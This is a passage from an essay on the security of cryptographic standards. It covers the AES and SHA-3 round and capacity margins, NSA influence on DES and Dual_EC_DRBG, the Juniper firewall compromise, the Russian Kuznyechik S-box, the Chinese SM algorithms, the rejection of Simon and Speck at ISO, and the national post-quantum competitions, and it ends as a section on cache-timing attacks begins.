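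| Rounds of AES-128 | Daemen and Rijmen, 1998 | Best in 2000 | Best by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^40 | 2^40 | 2^16 |
| 6 | 2^72 | 2^44 | 2^40 |
| 7 | – | 2^120 | 2^99 |

The 7-round attack from 2000 needed nearly every possible block to be encrypted, far more data than its successor needed. An attack that an Anthropic model found in July 2026 also stops at seven rounds. Callas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* that it requires an impossible amount of data (2^105). The AES weaknesses that have mattered in practice are in implementations, such as software whose timing leaks the key.

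AES therefore does well on the test of whether attacks stopped improving while capable people were still working on them. Its small margin turned out to be enough, but one case does not show that 30 percent would be enough for another cipher. The round count also gave no indication of the related-key attacks, whereas the complaints about the key schedule did.

### SHA-3 and the capacity dispute

SHA-3 raised a different question, because the dispute was about how much security NIST should promise in the first place. The winning design, Keccak, is a sponge. It keeps an internal state of 1,600 bits, divided into r bits that meet the input and output directly (the rate) and c bits that never do (the capacity). It works as follows:

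1. Start with a state of all zeros.
2. XOR the next r bits of the message into the rate, then scramble the whole state with a fixed public permutation of 24 cipher rounds. Repeat until the message runs out.
3. Read the output from the rate, scrambling again whenever more than r bits are needed.

An attacker can set the rate to anything by choosing the next piece of message, so only the capacity stands in the way. Two messages that reach the same c hidden bits lead to a collision, because the next pieces can cancel any difference in the rest. By the argument about pairs that applies to any fingerprint, finding them takes about 2^(c/2) attempts. The same shortcut helps with preimages, messages that produce a given fingerprint. The permutation is reversible, so an attacker can work forwards from the start and backwards from the fingerprint until the hidden bits match, again in about 2^(c/2)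 attempts each way. Guessing against the output itself costs 2^(d/2) for collisions and 2^d for preimages, where d is the output length. The security levels in bits are therefore

collisions: min(d/2, c/2); preimages: min(d, c/2).

The competition rules required d bits of preimage security for a d-bit output, so Keccak needed a capacity of c = 2d bits. In 2013, after Keccak had won, NIST proposed reducing the capacity to 256 bits for the two shorter outputs and 512 bits for the two longer ones.

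| Function | Capacity, 2013 proposal | Collisions / preimages | Capacity, final standard | Collisions / preimages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA3-224 | 256 | 112 / 128 | 448 | 112 / 224 |
| SHA3-256 | 256 | 128 / 128 | 512 | 128 / 256 |
| SHA3-384 | 512 | 192 / 256 | 768 | 192 / 384 |
| SHA3-512 | 512 | 256 / 256 | 1,024 | 256 / 512 |

The proposal would have left collision security unchanged and lowered preimage security to 128 or 256 bits, levels still far too high to attack in practice. The rate, which is the number of message bits absorbed each time the permutation runs, would have risen from 1,088 to 1,344 for SHA3-256 and from 576 to 1,088 for SHA3-512. Long messages would have been about 24 percent faster to hash with SHA3-256 and 89 percent faster with SHA3-512. The permutation and its 24 rounds would have stayed the same. Keccak's designers supported the change and noted that their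 submission had already offered adjustable capacity.

Critics objected that NIST was lowering, after the contest, a requirement that every entrant had sacrificed speed to meet. Users replacing the older SHA-2 functions would also get less preimage security than the output length led them to expect. The 2013 disclosures about the NSA had just made any reduction by NIST look suspicious. In November 2013 Kelsey, by then at NIST, proposed going back to c = 2d, and the 2015 standard did so. It also included two functions with adjustable output, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, which use the capacities of 256 and 512 that NIST had dropped for the fixed-length functions.

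The technical case for the 2013 proposal was good. No attacker will ever perform 2^256 operations, so the extra preimage security of SHA3-512 protects nobody. Bernstein calls its 2^512 level "useless" and argues that making the hash function slower to reach that level harms security if it leads developers to use a weaker hash function or none. But NIST also needed people to trust the standard, and by late 2013 withdrawing the proposal was probably less harmful than keeping it.

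### Are the margins too large?

Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who helped design the SHA-3 finalist BLAKE, thinks the problem goes well beyond capacity. He argues that designers start with many rounds because an early attack would eliminate their design, and that nobody has a reason to remove the extra rounds after the contest. Keccak's designers raised its rounds from 18 to 24 after a mathematical observation that covered all 18 rounds but led to no collision or preimage. The best collision attacks reach 5 rounds of standard SHA-3 and 6 of a weakened variant, so SHA-3's margin against collisions is at least 75 percent of its rounds.

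In *Too Much Crypto*, Aumasson proposed 9 rounds for AES-128 and 10 for SHA-3, which would make them 1.1 and 2.4 times as fast. For ChaCha, a cipher that web browsers use as an alternative to AES, he proposed 8 rounds instead of 20. He expects progress in attacks on such designs to level off, and notes that a spy who wants someone's data will find a software bug with far less effort than it takes to perform 2^90 operations. The hash function BLAKE3, which he co-designed, applies the idea by using fewer rounds than its predecessor. In *Too Much Crypto explained*, he reports that BLAKE3's users now include the file system OpenZFS and Rust's package manager.

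One of his examples is much weaker than he thought. He imagines an attack on AES-128 that takes 2^100 operations, run on 10 billion processor cores that each try 10 billion keys a second. The January 2020 version of the paper puts the time needed for a one-in-a-million chance of success at more than twelve thousand years. The correct figure is about twelve thousand seconds, or about three and a half hours, and the full search would take about 400 years. Nobody has such an attack or that many cores, but the example shows how much protection a cipher could lose if its security fell from 128 to 100 bits.

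ChaCha is a better reason for caution. Aumasson cited the slow progress against its 7-round version, from 2^248 operations in 2008 to 2^235 in 2019, as evidence that attacks were leveling off. By 2025, according to Fluri and colleagues, the best attack on that version took about 2^148 operations, a reduction by a factor of 2^87 in six years, and a more demanding attack reached seven and a half rounds. An 8-round ChaCha would still be safe in practice, but with a margin of about 6 percent. Aumasson's paper also mentions Kravatte, a design by the Keccak team that used as few as 4 rounds in places. The team aimed for 128-bit security, but cryptanalysts found an attack that takes about 2^51 operations and 2^65 data.

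Cutting rounds would also save much more work in SHA-3 than in AES. Removing one round from AES-128 would increase its speed by 10 percent but require new chips worldwide, so there is little reason to do it. Aumasson's case for fewer rounds is much stronger for SHA-3, where more than half the work may be unnecessary, and Keccak's designers have published a 12-round version. He limits his argument to ciphers and hash functions, and acknowledges that schemes with more elaborate mathematics have failed badly, including a family of elliptic curves whose security fell from 128 bits to 59.

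## The NSA's influence on public standards, from DES to Dual_EC_DRBG

Many people distrusted NIST's 2013 proposal for SHA-3 because of the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects US government communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness in a public standard if nobody else knows about it. It has advised on NIST's cryptographic standards since the 1970s, and US law requires NIST to consult it. The NSA's advice has strengthened some standards and weakened others, and outsiders have sometimes needed many years to find out which standards it weakened.

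### DES

In 1973 and 1974, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked the public to submit ciphers. IBM sent the only suitable one, a descendant of its Lucifer cipher, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected soon after the bureau published the design in 1975. They estimated that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, would cost about $20 million and could try all 2^56 keys in 20 hours. Officials disputed the estimate, and DES became a standard in 1977. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a key-search machine for less than $250,000. It had about 1,800 custom chips, tested around 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key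 in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. NIST did not move to withdraw DES until 2004.

Edward Felten of Princeton and Steve Lipner of Microsoft were among the seven outside experts whose reports appear in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Felten knew of no technical reason for cutting the DES key from 64 bits to 56, since DES would have been just as fast with 64. Lipner noted that a shorter key made chips easier to build in the 1970s, but he was comparing 56 bits with Lucifer's 128, so his point hardly explains the cut from 64.

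The other suspicious change was to the S-boxes, eight tables that each replace 6 bits with 4. Neither IBM nor the NSA would explain why the final tables differed from IBM's earlier ones, and critics feared that the new tables hid a weakness.

The explanation turned out to be differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker asks for encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a fixed way. A poor S-box turns a given input difference into a particular output difference unusually often. If this happens in every round, many pairs have a predictable difference just before the last round. The attacker then guesses part of the last round's key, undoes that round and counts how often the expected difference appears.

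*Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) broke an 8-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC and beat exhaustive search on versions with up to 15 rounds. Two years later, Biham and Shamir extended the attack to the full 16 rounds, using 2^47 chosen messages. In 1994, IBM's Don Coppersmith explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the attack had done so poorly because the designers of DES had built in safeguards against it from the start. He also showed that the attack needed more than 10^15 bytes of chosen data.

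IBM researchers had discovered the technique in 1974, and the NSA had asked them to keep it secret, according to the journalist Steven Levy, whom Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard* cites. Coppersmith explained the secrecy by saying that the technique worked against many other ciphers. It apparently worked on Lucifer too. Lipner wrote that Lucifer with its original S-boxes gave significantly less than 56 bits of security against anyone who knew the attack, despite its much longer key.

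The secrecy therefore hid the reasons for both a change that weakened DES and one that strengthened it. Outsiders could calculate the effect of the short key at once, but needed about 15 years to learn that the S-boxes were good. Similarly, the NSA published its first SHA hash function in 1993 and two years later added a small rotation step to correct a flaw it did not describe, creating SHA-1. In 1998 two French researchers published an attack that worked on the original but not on SHA-1.

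### How Dual_EC_DRBG works

Cryptographic software needs random numbers both for secret keys and for values it sends openly, such as the nonces (one-time numbers) exchanged at the start of a connection. A generator produces both from a short random seed. An eavesdropper who can use the open values to predict the secret ones can decrypt the messages.

Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator supplied by the NSA, uses two public points, P and Q, on a standard elliptic curve. Adding P to itself s times gives the point sP, and x(sP) is that point's x-coordinate. The generator keeps a secret 256-bit number s, called its state. At each step i, it updates the state and computes a number r:

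sᵢ = x(sᵢ₋₁P)

rᵢ = x(sᵢQ)

It then drops the top 16 bits of rᵢ and outputs the remaining 240, or 30 bytes. Recovering sᵢ from rᵢ would normally mean solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which nobody can do at this size. But someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can avoid the problem:

1. Take one 30-byte output and try all 2^16 values of the missing bits. About half give the x-coordinate of a point on the curve, which leaves about 2^15 candidates.
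2. Multiply each candidate point R by d. For the correct candidate, R = sᵢQ, so dR = sᵢ(dQ) = sᵢP. The x-coordinate of this point is the generator's next state, sᵢ₊₁.
3. Use each candidate state to predict the next output, and discard those that do not match.

The curve equation gives two possible points for each x-coordinate, R and −R, but both lead to the same next state. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, Shumow and Ferguson ran experiments with their own Q and always found the right state from 32 bytes of output. The attacker can then compute everything the generator produces until it takes in fresh randomness.

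Whoever chooses the points can easily learn d by picking a secret number e, publishing Q = eP and calculating d as the inverse of e. For anyone else, finding d would be as hard as breaking elliptic-curve cryptography in general. An outsider can therefore prove that a back door is possible, but not that anyone knows d.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes a practical test that the three and seven colleagues posted in April 2014. The team replaced the points in four software libraries with points for which they knew d. On a 16-processor cluster, recovering the state from an encrypted web connection took about two seconds for RSA Security's C library and at most about three hours for Microsoft's. A month later Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in a talk that he had challenged critics to do exactly this and that nobody had.

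### Early doubts and late withdrawal

In July 2004, Don Johnson gave a public presentation of Dual_EC_DRBG, hosted by NIST. That October, NIST's John Kelsey asked him where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for a random private key. Q could have been generated in a way that made it much harder for the designers to know d, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

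By January 2005, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of the Canadian company Certicom had described the back door, and ways to prevent it, in a patent application. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft also reported it that year to the industry committee drafting a parallel standard. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that existing devices using them needed government certification. Bart Preneel of KU Leuven, another member of the 2014 panel, called this argument very weak. Devices can communicate even if they use different random number generators, so NIST could have recommended new points without disrupting the old devices.

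A second warning came in 2006, when Kristian Gjøsteen, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, showed that the output was biased. Releasing fewer bits at each step would have reduced the bias and closed the back door. If the generator had dropped half of each 256-bit number, as Shumow and Ferguson later suggested, an attacker would have had to try 2^128 candidates instead of 2^16. NIST published the standard in June 2006 with the bias intact. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points but recommended against it, and products had to use the NSA's points to be certified.

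In the first version, an attacker who saw only 30 bytes of output lost track of the state if software mixed in new data before each request for random numbers. In March 2007, NIST added another update of the state at the end of each request. The attacker could then compute the updated state and had only to guess the new data. The official purpose was to protect earlier numbers if someone stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler and faster change would have done this better. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, Tanja Lange noticed the change only in January 2014. Nobody has shown that the NSA asked for the change.

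In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Ferguson presented the attack at a cryptography conference and stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. Schneier's *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* brought the attack to a wider audience that November and advised against using the generator. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number and kept the standard.

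On 5 September 2013, the *New York Times* and other newspapers reported on classified documents describing an NSA program to weaken commercial encryption. The *Times* wrote that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised against using the algorithm within days, removed it from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014, and published the final revision in June 2015. More than 50 certified products had included Dual_EC_DRBG, and RSA Security's BSAFE library had used it by default. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made it the default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

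Nobody has published d, so the evidence that the NSA had it is circumstantial, but it is strong. The agency chose the points in secret, blocked a safer way of choosing them and paid a company to use the generator.

Brown and Vanstone found the flaw through public review about six months after the workshop, but NIST did not advise people to stop using the generator until more than six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. When SIKE was broken, its designer accepted the result almost immediately, and anyone could confirm it by running a program. With Dual_EC_DRBG, there was no proof that anyone held the key, and NIST treated that as a reason to do nothing.

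### The Juniper firewalls

In October 2008, more than a year after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, Juniper Networks added Dual_EC_DRBG to the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and government agencies used to encrypt traffic between offices. Juniper replaced the NSA's Q with its own and has never explained how it chose the new value. It also intended to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack.

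*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Two routines shared a loop counter, and the first set it so high that the program skipped the loop containing the second generator. The same release lengthened the firewall's public nonces from 20 bytes to 32, which exposed enough raw output for the attack. The laboratory that certified the product missed the loop-counter error.

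In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a value of their own. Anyone who knew the matching d could decrypt recorded traffic, and Juniper shipped the altered code until it disclosed the intrusion in December 2015. Ordinary testing could not have revealed the change, because the output looks equally random with either Q. Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the firewalls, installed their own Q and decrypted its connections from captured traffic. Juniper's first repair restored its original Q, and the company agreed to remove the generator only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

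The case undermines the idea that a back door can be safe if only one agency has the key. The intruders did not need to steal the original d. They only had to change a constant, because Juniper had already built everything else the attack required.

### The 2014 review of NIST

After the 2013 disclosures, NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology for an outside review, and the committee recruited seven experts. NIST staff acknowledged to the experts that they had asked whether Dual_EC_DRBG had a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardize an algorithm that could have one. Felten, one of the experts, concluded that NIST had acted in good faith but had deferred to the NSA on both the bias in the generator's output and the choice of its elliptic curve points.

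One reason was that NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves. In an internal draft about the generator's security, Kelsey had asked for help from "one of the NSA guys" and added, "I'm really blowing smoke here." The experts also found that NIST had not properly recorded who raised which concerns or how it resolved them. Preneel was less willing than Felten to clear NIST. He had not seen the original documents and wrote that he could not tell whether NIST had been complicit.

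The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions, use open competitions where appropriate and reject the NSA's advice when necessary. By February 2015, NIST had directed another $6 million to cryptography and related security work (NIST, 2015). It had also promised to publish comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it, and to let people appeal if it failed to follow its procedures. It was still revising its agreement with the NSA. NIST published the final version of its new procedures the following year (Regenscheid, 2016, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*).

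These changes deal with the failures the panel identified, but the legal duty to consult the NSA remained, and so did much of the distrust. That distrust counted against Simon and Speck, two ciphers the NSA designed. Critics still mention Dual_EC_DRBG when the agency says that post-quantum schemes do not need to be paired with an older scheme as a backup.

### Would a competition have prevented it?

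An open competition would very probably have eliminated Dual_EC_DRBG, which was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and produced biased output. It survived because the standard offered four generators, so NIST never had to choose between them. In a contest for one place, it would have lost on speed alone. Rival teams would also have had good reason to ask where Q came from, and NIST's later rules against classified designs would have disallowed the NSA's answer.

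A competition without serious rivals offers much less protection. Bernstein points out that the first cryptographic competition produced DES, which had an inadequate key. IBM, which designed DES, had no serious competitor in the 1970s, and the public never learned how the designers had chosen the S-boxes. Bernstein calls competitions "not a panacea", though he can think of many more failures among algorithms chosen without them.

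Even a published method for generating constants may leave room for manipulation. In the 1990s the NSA fed numbers called seeds into SHA-1 to produce the elliptic curves that NIST recommends. NIST has checked that the seeds give the right curves, but the NSA chose the seeds. If the agency secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could have found such a curve by trying about a million seeds. No evidence suggests that it did, and Preneel wrote that most experts believe the curves have no back door. In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2014), Bernstein, Chou and colleagues argue that how hard such sabotage is depends partly on the criteria the public uses to accept a curve. Felten recommended choosing new seeds in a demonstrably random public process, which would prevent anyone from searching for a bad curve this way.

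A saboteur could also wait until the contest is over. NIST's proposal to reduce SHA-3's capacity shows that important parameters can still change at that stage. The 2007 revision of Dual_EC_DRBG shows how much a single added step can matter. Dan Brown, one of the first people to find the Dual_EC_DRBG back door, warned during the post-quantum process that small changes can have big effects on security. Publishing every change with its reasons and reopening the review would make late sabotage harder. These measures would not stop an agency from paying a company to use a weak option, or an intruder from altering a constant in the company's code.

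Competitions offer the least protection against attacks that an agency already knows and keeps secret. The agency could simply stay silent while a weak candidate won, without submitting a design or altering a constant. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis some 16 years before Biham and Shamir published it, more than twice as long as the longest public review in NIST's four competitions. If the National Bureau of Standards had run an AES-style contest in 1975, its reviewers could easily have chosen a cipher that the NSA already knew how to break.

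## National ciphers and distrust between states

A government that doubts another country's standards can write its own. Russia and China have done so for years, and South Korea and Malaysia have recently invited post-quantum designs. Foreigners then have to decide whether to trust these standards, sometimes with less information than NIST's critics had.

### The Russian substitution table

Russia standardized the hash function Streebog in 2012 and the block cipher Kuznyechik in 2015. Their designers worked in secret, without a competition, according to *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* (Perrin, 2020). Both use the same S-box, a table called π that replaces each byte with another (0 becomes 252, 1 becomes 238). The specification lists the 256 entries but does not explain them.

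In August 2015, Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko announced in *Reverse-Engineering the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznyechik and Stribob* that π had a hidden structure. They calculated that a random table had at most a 2^−82.7 chance of having differential properties as good as π's. Someone testing a trillion random tables a second would need about 250,000 years to find one, so the designers must have used a cleverer search or built the table from a formula. The three researchers worked out a way to compute π from simpler parts, and Perrin and Udovenko later found a second, quite different one.

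The third and simplest came in Perrin (2019), in *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik*. It treats bytes as the 256 elements of a finite field, in which every element except zero is a power of one fixed element α. To look up a byte:

1. Write the byte as α^l, with l between 1 and 255.
2. Divide l by 17, which gives a quotient j and a remainder i.
3. If i is not zero, i selects one of 16 groups of outputs and j selects a place within that group.
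4. The 15 bytes for which i is zero, together with the byte 0, fill the one place left over in each group.

Perrin called this structure a TKlog, after TK26, the Russian technical committee behind the two standards. About 2^82.6 of the roughly 2^1684 tables that use every byte value exactly once have this structure, so a random one would have it with a probability of about 2^−1601. Perrin defined the family after studying the table, which makes a chance match look less likely than it is. But even if 2^1000 other families of the same size would have looked just as suspicious, the chance of a random table belonging to any of them would be at most about 2^−601.

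A few months earlier, Shishkin and Marshalko (2018), the Russian editors of the ISO draft, had given their account in *A Memo on Kuznyechik S-Box*. They wrote that the designers found π in 2007 by a pseudorandom search, and they listed the properties it had to have. One was that no quadratic equations should link the table's inputs to its outputs, which would have helped against the algebraic attack that Courtois and Pieprzyk had proposed for AES. They also wrote that "no secret structure was enforced" and that any table can be described in many ways. The latter is true, but very few tables have a description as short as π's.

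After Perrin's paper, the designers called the TKlog a coincidence. In October 2019, Perrin met the table's reputed designer at an ISO meeting in Paris. The designer again said that the table was random and that he had lost the program that generated it.

Neither Perrin nor anyone since has found an attack that uses the structure. His concern came partly from a 2017 thesis by Arnaud Bannier, which showed that one type of back door requires an S-box that maps certain evenly spaced groups of inputs to groups of the same kind. In π, only the output groups have that form. Streebog's next step, which mixes the bytes, interacts with both kinds of group in a way Perrin did not fully understand. The designers had specified that step as a 64 × 64 grid of zeros and ones without mentioning that a much simpler 8 × 8 matrix describes it.

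So the designers' story is almost certainly wrong or badly incomplete, but this does not prove there is a back door. They may have wanted a table that was easy to build in hardware and kept the method secret out of habit. The unexplained S-boxes in DES turned out to make the cipher stronger. Perrin argued that users did not need to determine the designers' motive, and advised against using or standardizing either algorithm until the designers explained the whole process.

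### China's SM algorithms

China's equivalents have met less resistance abroad. The dates below come from the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026).

| Algorithm | Type | Chinese industry standard | Chinese national standard | ISO standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM2 | Elliptic-curve signatures and encryption | 2012 | 2016 | 2018 (signatures) |
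| SM3 | Hash function | 2012 | 2016 | 2018 |
| SM4 | Block cipher | 2012 | 2016 | 2021 |
| ZUC | Stream cipher | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |

SM4 became public in 2006 as part of a Chinese Wi-Fi standard, and its S-box also came without an explanation. The following year, Fen Liu and colleagues worked out that the S-box used inversion in a finite field, as the AES S-box does. Outsiders had studied that operation for years, so the discovery caused much less alarm than Perrin's. Xiaoyun Wang, whose team found the first MD5 collision, led the design of SM3, which resembles the American SHA-256.

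Attacks by foreign researchers led to improvements in the Chinese cipher ZUC. Hongjun Wu and colleagues in Singapore found that an early version could produce identical output from two different starting values, which can expose the messages. The designers changed the setup step before ZUC became an option in 4G mobile networks.

Under Chinese law, "commercial" cryptography protects information that is not a state secret. The SM algorithms are commercial in this sense, so they show what China recommends to its banks and companies, but not what its government uses for its most sensitive messages. The US, by contrast, has approved AES, a Belgian design, for top-secret documents.

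### Simon and Speck at ISO

The NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of small, fast block ciphers, in June 2013, days after the first Snowden disclosures. Simon was designed for hardware and Speck for software. The NSA did not include the customary design rationale, an account of which attacks the designers tried and why they chose each constant and number of rounds. In 2014 the US proposed both for an ISO standard, and two of the NSA's designers became the project's editors.

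Of the first four countries to respond, the US and Russia voiced support, while Germany and Norway were opposed. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, one of the designers argued that it was not the designers' job to supply a rationale. An NSA colleague who had worked on the standardization of Dual_EC_DRBG called that episode the elephant in the room and said it was time to move on.

More than a dozen of the experts involved feared that the NSA could break the ciphers, according to a Reuters report quoted in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (Schneier, 2017). Chris Mitchell, a British delegate who supported the ciphers, noted that nobody had broken either one but told Reuters that trust in US government participants was "now non-existent", as The Fiscal Times reported.

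In the first full ballot, which closed in February 2017, 15 countries voted yes, 8 voted no and 26 abstained. The yes votes were 65 percent of those cast, just short of the two-thirds normally needed. Many of the countries that voted no gave the missing rationale as one reason. The NSA's editors then promised to write one. The document appeared that summer and mostly cited other people's attacks, but it also claimed a security margin of at least 25 percent for every version, so ISO's experts tried to reproduce that figure from the document's statements.

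The document said that simple statistical patterns lasted for 37 rounds of Simon with a 128-bit block and key. Combining many patterns might extend this by 50 percent, to 55.5 rounds, which the document called a very conservative estimate. An attacker can usually add a round at each end, bringing the total to 57.5 of the cipher's 68 rounds and leaving a margin of about 15 percent. The NSA then changed the 50 percent to 25 percent, which raises the margin to 29 percent, and said readers had mistaken an upper bound for an exact value. The editors refused a request to explain this to delegates who were not native English speakers.

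They also refused to answer when delegates asked whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The answers would have done little to reassure a suspicious delegate, because nobody could have checked a "no". Reasons for the number of rounds would have been more useful, because outsiders could have tested them.

The second ballot passed 15 to 7, but the objections continued, and the third failed 14 to 8. In April 2018, 16 countries met in Wuhan, and 8 voted to cancel the project, 4 voted to continue it and 4 abstained. The working group said the decision was not a judgment on the ciphers' security. In *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, Schneier (2018) doubted that the ciphers contained back doors, and so far the public record supports him. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best attack on the smallest version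 of Simon reaches 23 of its 32 rounds, and the best on the smallest version of Speck reaches 14 of 22. ISO probably turned down two sound ciphers, but it had no good way to know they were sound, and it already had alternatives whose designers answered questions.

### China's post-quantum competition

In February 2025, the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards announced NGCC, a worldwide call for new public-key schemes, hash functions and block ciphers. Experts saw the call as a response to fears of American back doors and as part of a wider push for self-reliance, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts*. Designers could submit public-key schemes and hash functions from October 2025 until the end of April 2026 and revise them until the end of June. Submissions of block ciphers are to follow.

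The institute published 119 candidates in September 2026, compared with 69 in NIST's post-quantum contest. Reviewers had posted 104 findings by the third day, according to Ivezic's *NGCC Round 1* (2026). The first day's findings came from an AI-assisted search for coding errors, and on the second day other researchers broke five designs outright. After two months, a team from Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China had collected 556 findings, according to *中国大模型揪出数十个新加密标准漏洞 AI展现高效审查能力* (2026), on the Chinese news site 中华网. That total mixes programming bugs with mathematical weaknesses, so it is a poor guide to how many designs will survive. Attackers also broke some of NIST's candidates within days.

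The program also reflects a technical disagreement with the US. Xiaoyun Wang, now a professor at Tsinghua University, has said that standards based on algebraic lattices "have some degree of security degradation", as quoted in Fine Day Radio's *China Expected to Set New Encryption Standards Within 3 Years, Expert Predicts*. She prefers lattices without the extra structure, as in S-Cloud+, a scheme she helped design. After the AI-found results on structured lattices, her Tsinghua colleague Anyu Wang similarly told state television that the main American standards were less secure than people had thought. He added that the new attack needs a large quantum computer that does not yet exist (王 (2026), in *AI破解“抗量子密码” 网络安全何以保障*). Both have an interest in the outcome, but the concern is not unique to China, since FrodoKEM's designers avoided structured lattices for the same reason.

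China has borrowed much of NIST's method, including public candidates, several competition rounds and a status report after each. In the Chinese text of its presentation, the Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards also reserves the right to modify the winning algorithms and their implementations, which the English text beside it omits. NIST also changes details after choosing a winner, so this power is not suspicious in itself. But foreign reviewers would have to examine the finished standard again, and Chinese experts expect standards within about three years of March 2026.

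### South Korea and Malaysia

South Korea's KpqC competition began with 16 candidates in 2022 and chose four in January 2025: the signature schemes AIMer and HAETAE, and the key encapsulation mechanisms NTRU+ and SMAUG-T. An AIMer signature proves that the signer knows the input to a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. In 2023 Fukang Liu and colleagues published a theoretical attack on AIM, the one-way function in AIMer's first version. The attack relied on several of AIM's S-boxes receiving the same input. The designers replaced AIM with AIM2, which adds a different constant to each of those inputs and uses different S-boxes. The winning version of AIMer is based on AIM2.

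Fluri and colleagues nevertheless list AIMer among the schemes with a known practical break. The 2023 attack is far too slow to run, so it does not explain that listing, and the name "AIMer" covers both versions. The listing alone therefore does not show that the winning version is broken.

The KAZ family did much worse. Its Malaysian designers entered its signature scheme in NIST's second signature competition, where it did not get past the first round. They later submitted the family to Malaysia's own program, MySEAL 2.0. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and China Telecom then broke the whole family. *A Visit to KAZ Attack* (Hu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) corrected an error in one of that team's formulas and simplified the attack, which recovers the private key from two signatures. In a national contest that attracted only local reviewers, this weakness might have gone unnoticed.

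### What a rival accepts as evidence

ISO approval is weaker evidence of a cipher's security than it looks. Many national standards bodies lack the specialists to assess a cipher and either abstain or approve by default. ISO approved the SM algorithms but not the NSA's Simon and Speck, although no published attack breaks the full version of any of them. The main differences were the NSA's reputation and its refusal to explain its designs.

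Explanations help most when outsiders can check them. A designer can show that a constant follows from a simple rule, or that a given number of rounds blocks a given attack. Outsiders could not check the explanation in the Russian memo because nobody could rerun the search it described. Even a good explanation cannot rule out an attack that only the designers know, so a cautious state will also want its own experts to try to break the scheme.

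Foreign experts already do much of this cryptanalysis. Jintai Ding's team at Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University says in the university's *Research Output* that it has broken GeMSS, LUOV and VOX, all candidates in NIST's competitions. A published attack by a rival state's researchers is excellent evidence of a weakness because anyone can verify it. Their silence is much weaker evidence of security, since their government may keep a good attack secret. Each state therefore has to rely partly on private analysis that it cannot show the other.

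A state that trusts only its own ciphers can still protect its own communications, because its rival does not need to trust them. Distrust becomes a problem when both states must rely on the same algorithm. Suppose a state publishes the hash of its records as a commitment and lets a rival inspect them later. If it secretly knows how to find collisions in that hash function, it can prepare two sets of records with the same hash and show whichever suits it. The inspecting state would therefore want to choose the hash function, whereas the state whose secrets are at stake would want to choose an encryption algorithm. Some protocols use the same hash function both to commit a state to its data and to hide that data, so neither side can safely let the other choose it.

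The two states could require both national algorithms, which would take more computation. They could also take a public design with a long record of failed attacks and generate its arbitrary constants together. If each side contributed a random number, the side that revealed its number second could choose it to get a favorable result. The usual remedy is for both sides to commit to their numbers before revealing them, but that requires a hash function they already trust. Delegates could avoid this circularity by rolling dice in the same room, if they agreed beforehand exactly how to turn the rolls into constants.

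## Attacks on implementations of algorithms that passed review

Two states that agree on an algorithm still have to run it, and an attacker can target the program or the chip instead of the mathematics. An algorithm is a rule for turning inputs into outputs. An implementation is a program or circuit that carries out the rule, using time, power and memory. In the games that define a break, the attacker sees only the outputs, but a real attacker may also have a side channel, such as the device's timing or power use. The implementation can also contain mistakes that make its outputs differ from those the algorithm specifies.

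Competitions mostly judge the algorithm, and NIST's minimum first-round checks of post-quantum code covered only test values and speed. This is partly reasonable, because a team writes reference code to explain its design, and a flaw in one program is no reason to reject the algorithm. But developers copy reference code, including its flaws, into products.

### Cache timing and AES

Fast AES software usually combines the S-box with the mixing step in four precomputed tables, each with 256 4-byte entries. In the first round, the program looks up entry p ⊕ k, where p is a byte of the message, k is a byte of the key and ⊕ means XOR. Processors keep recently used memory in a small, fast store called a cache, which they typically fill in 64-byte lines. A lookup is faster if its line is already in the cache, so encryption time depends on the key.

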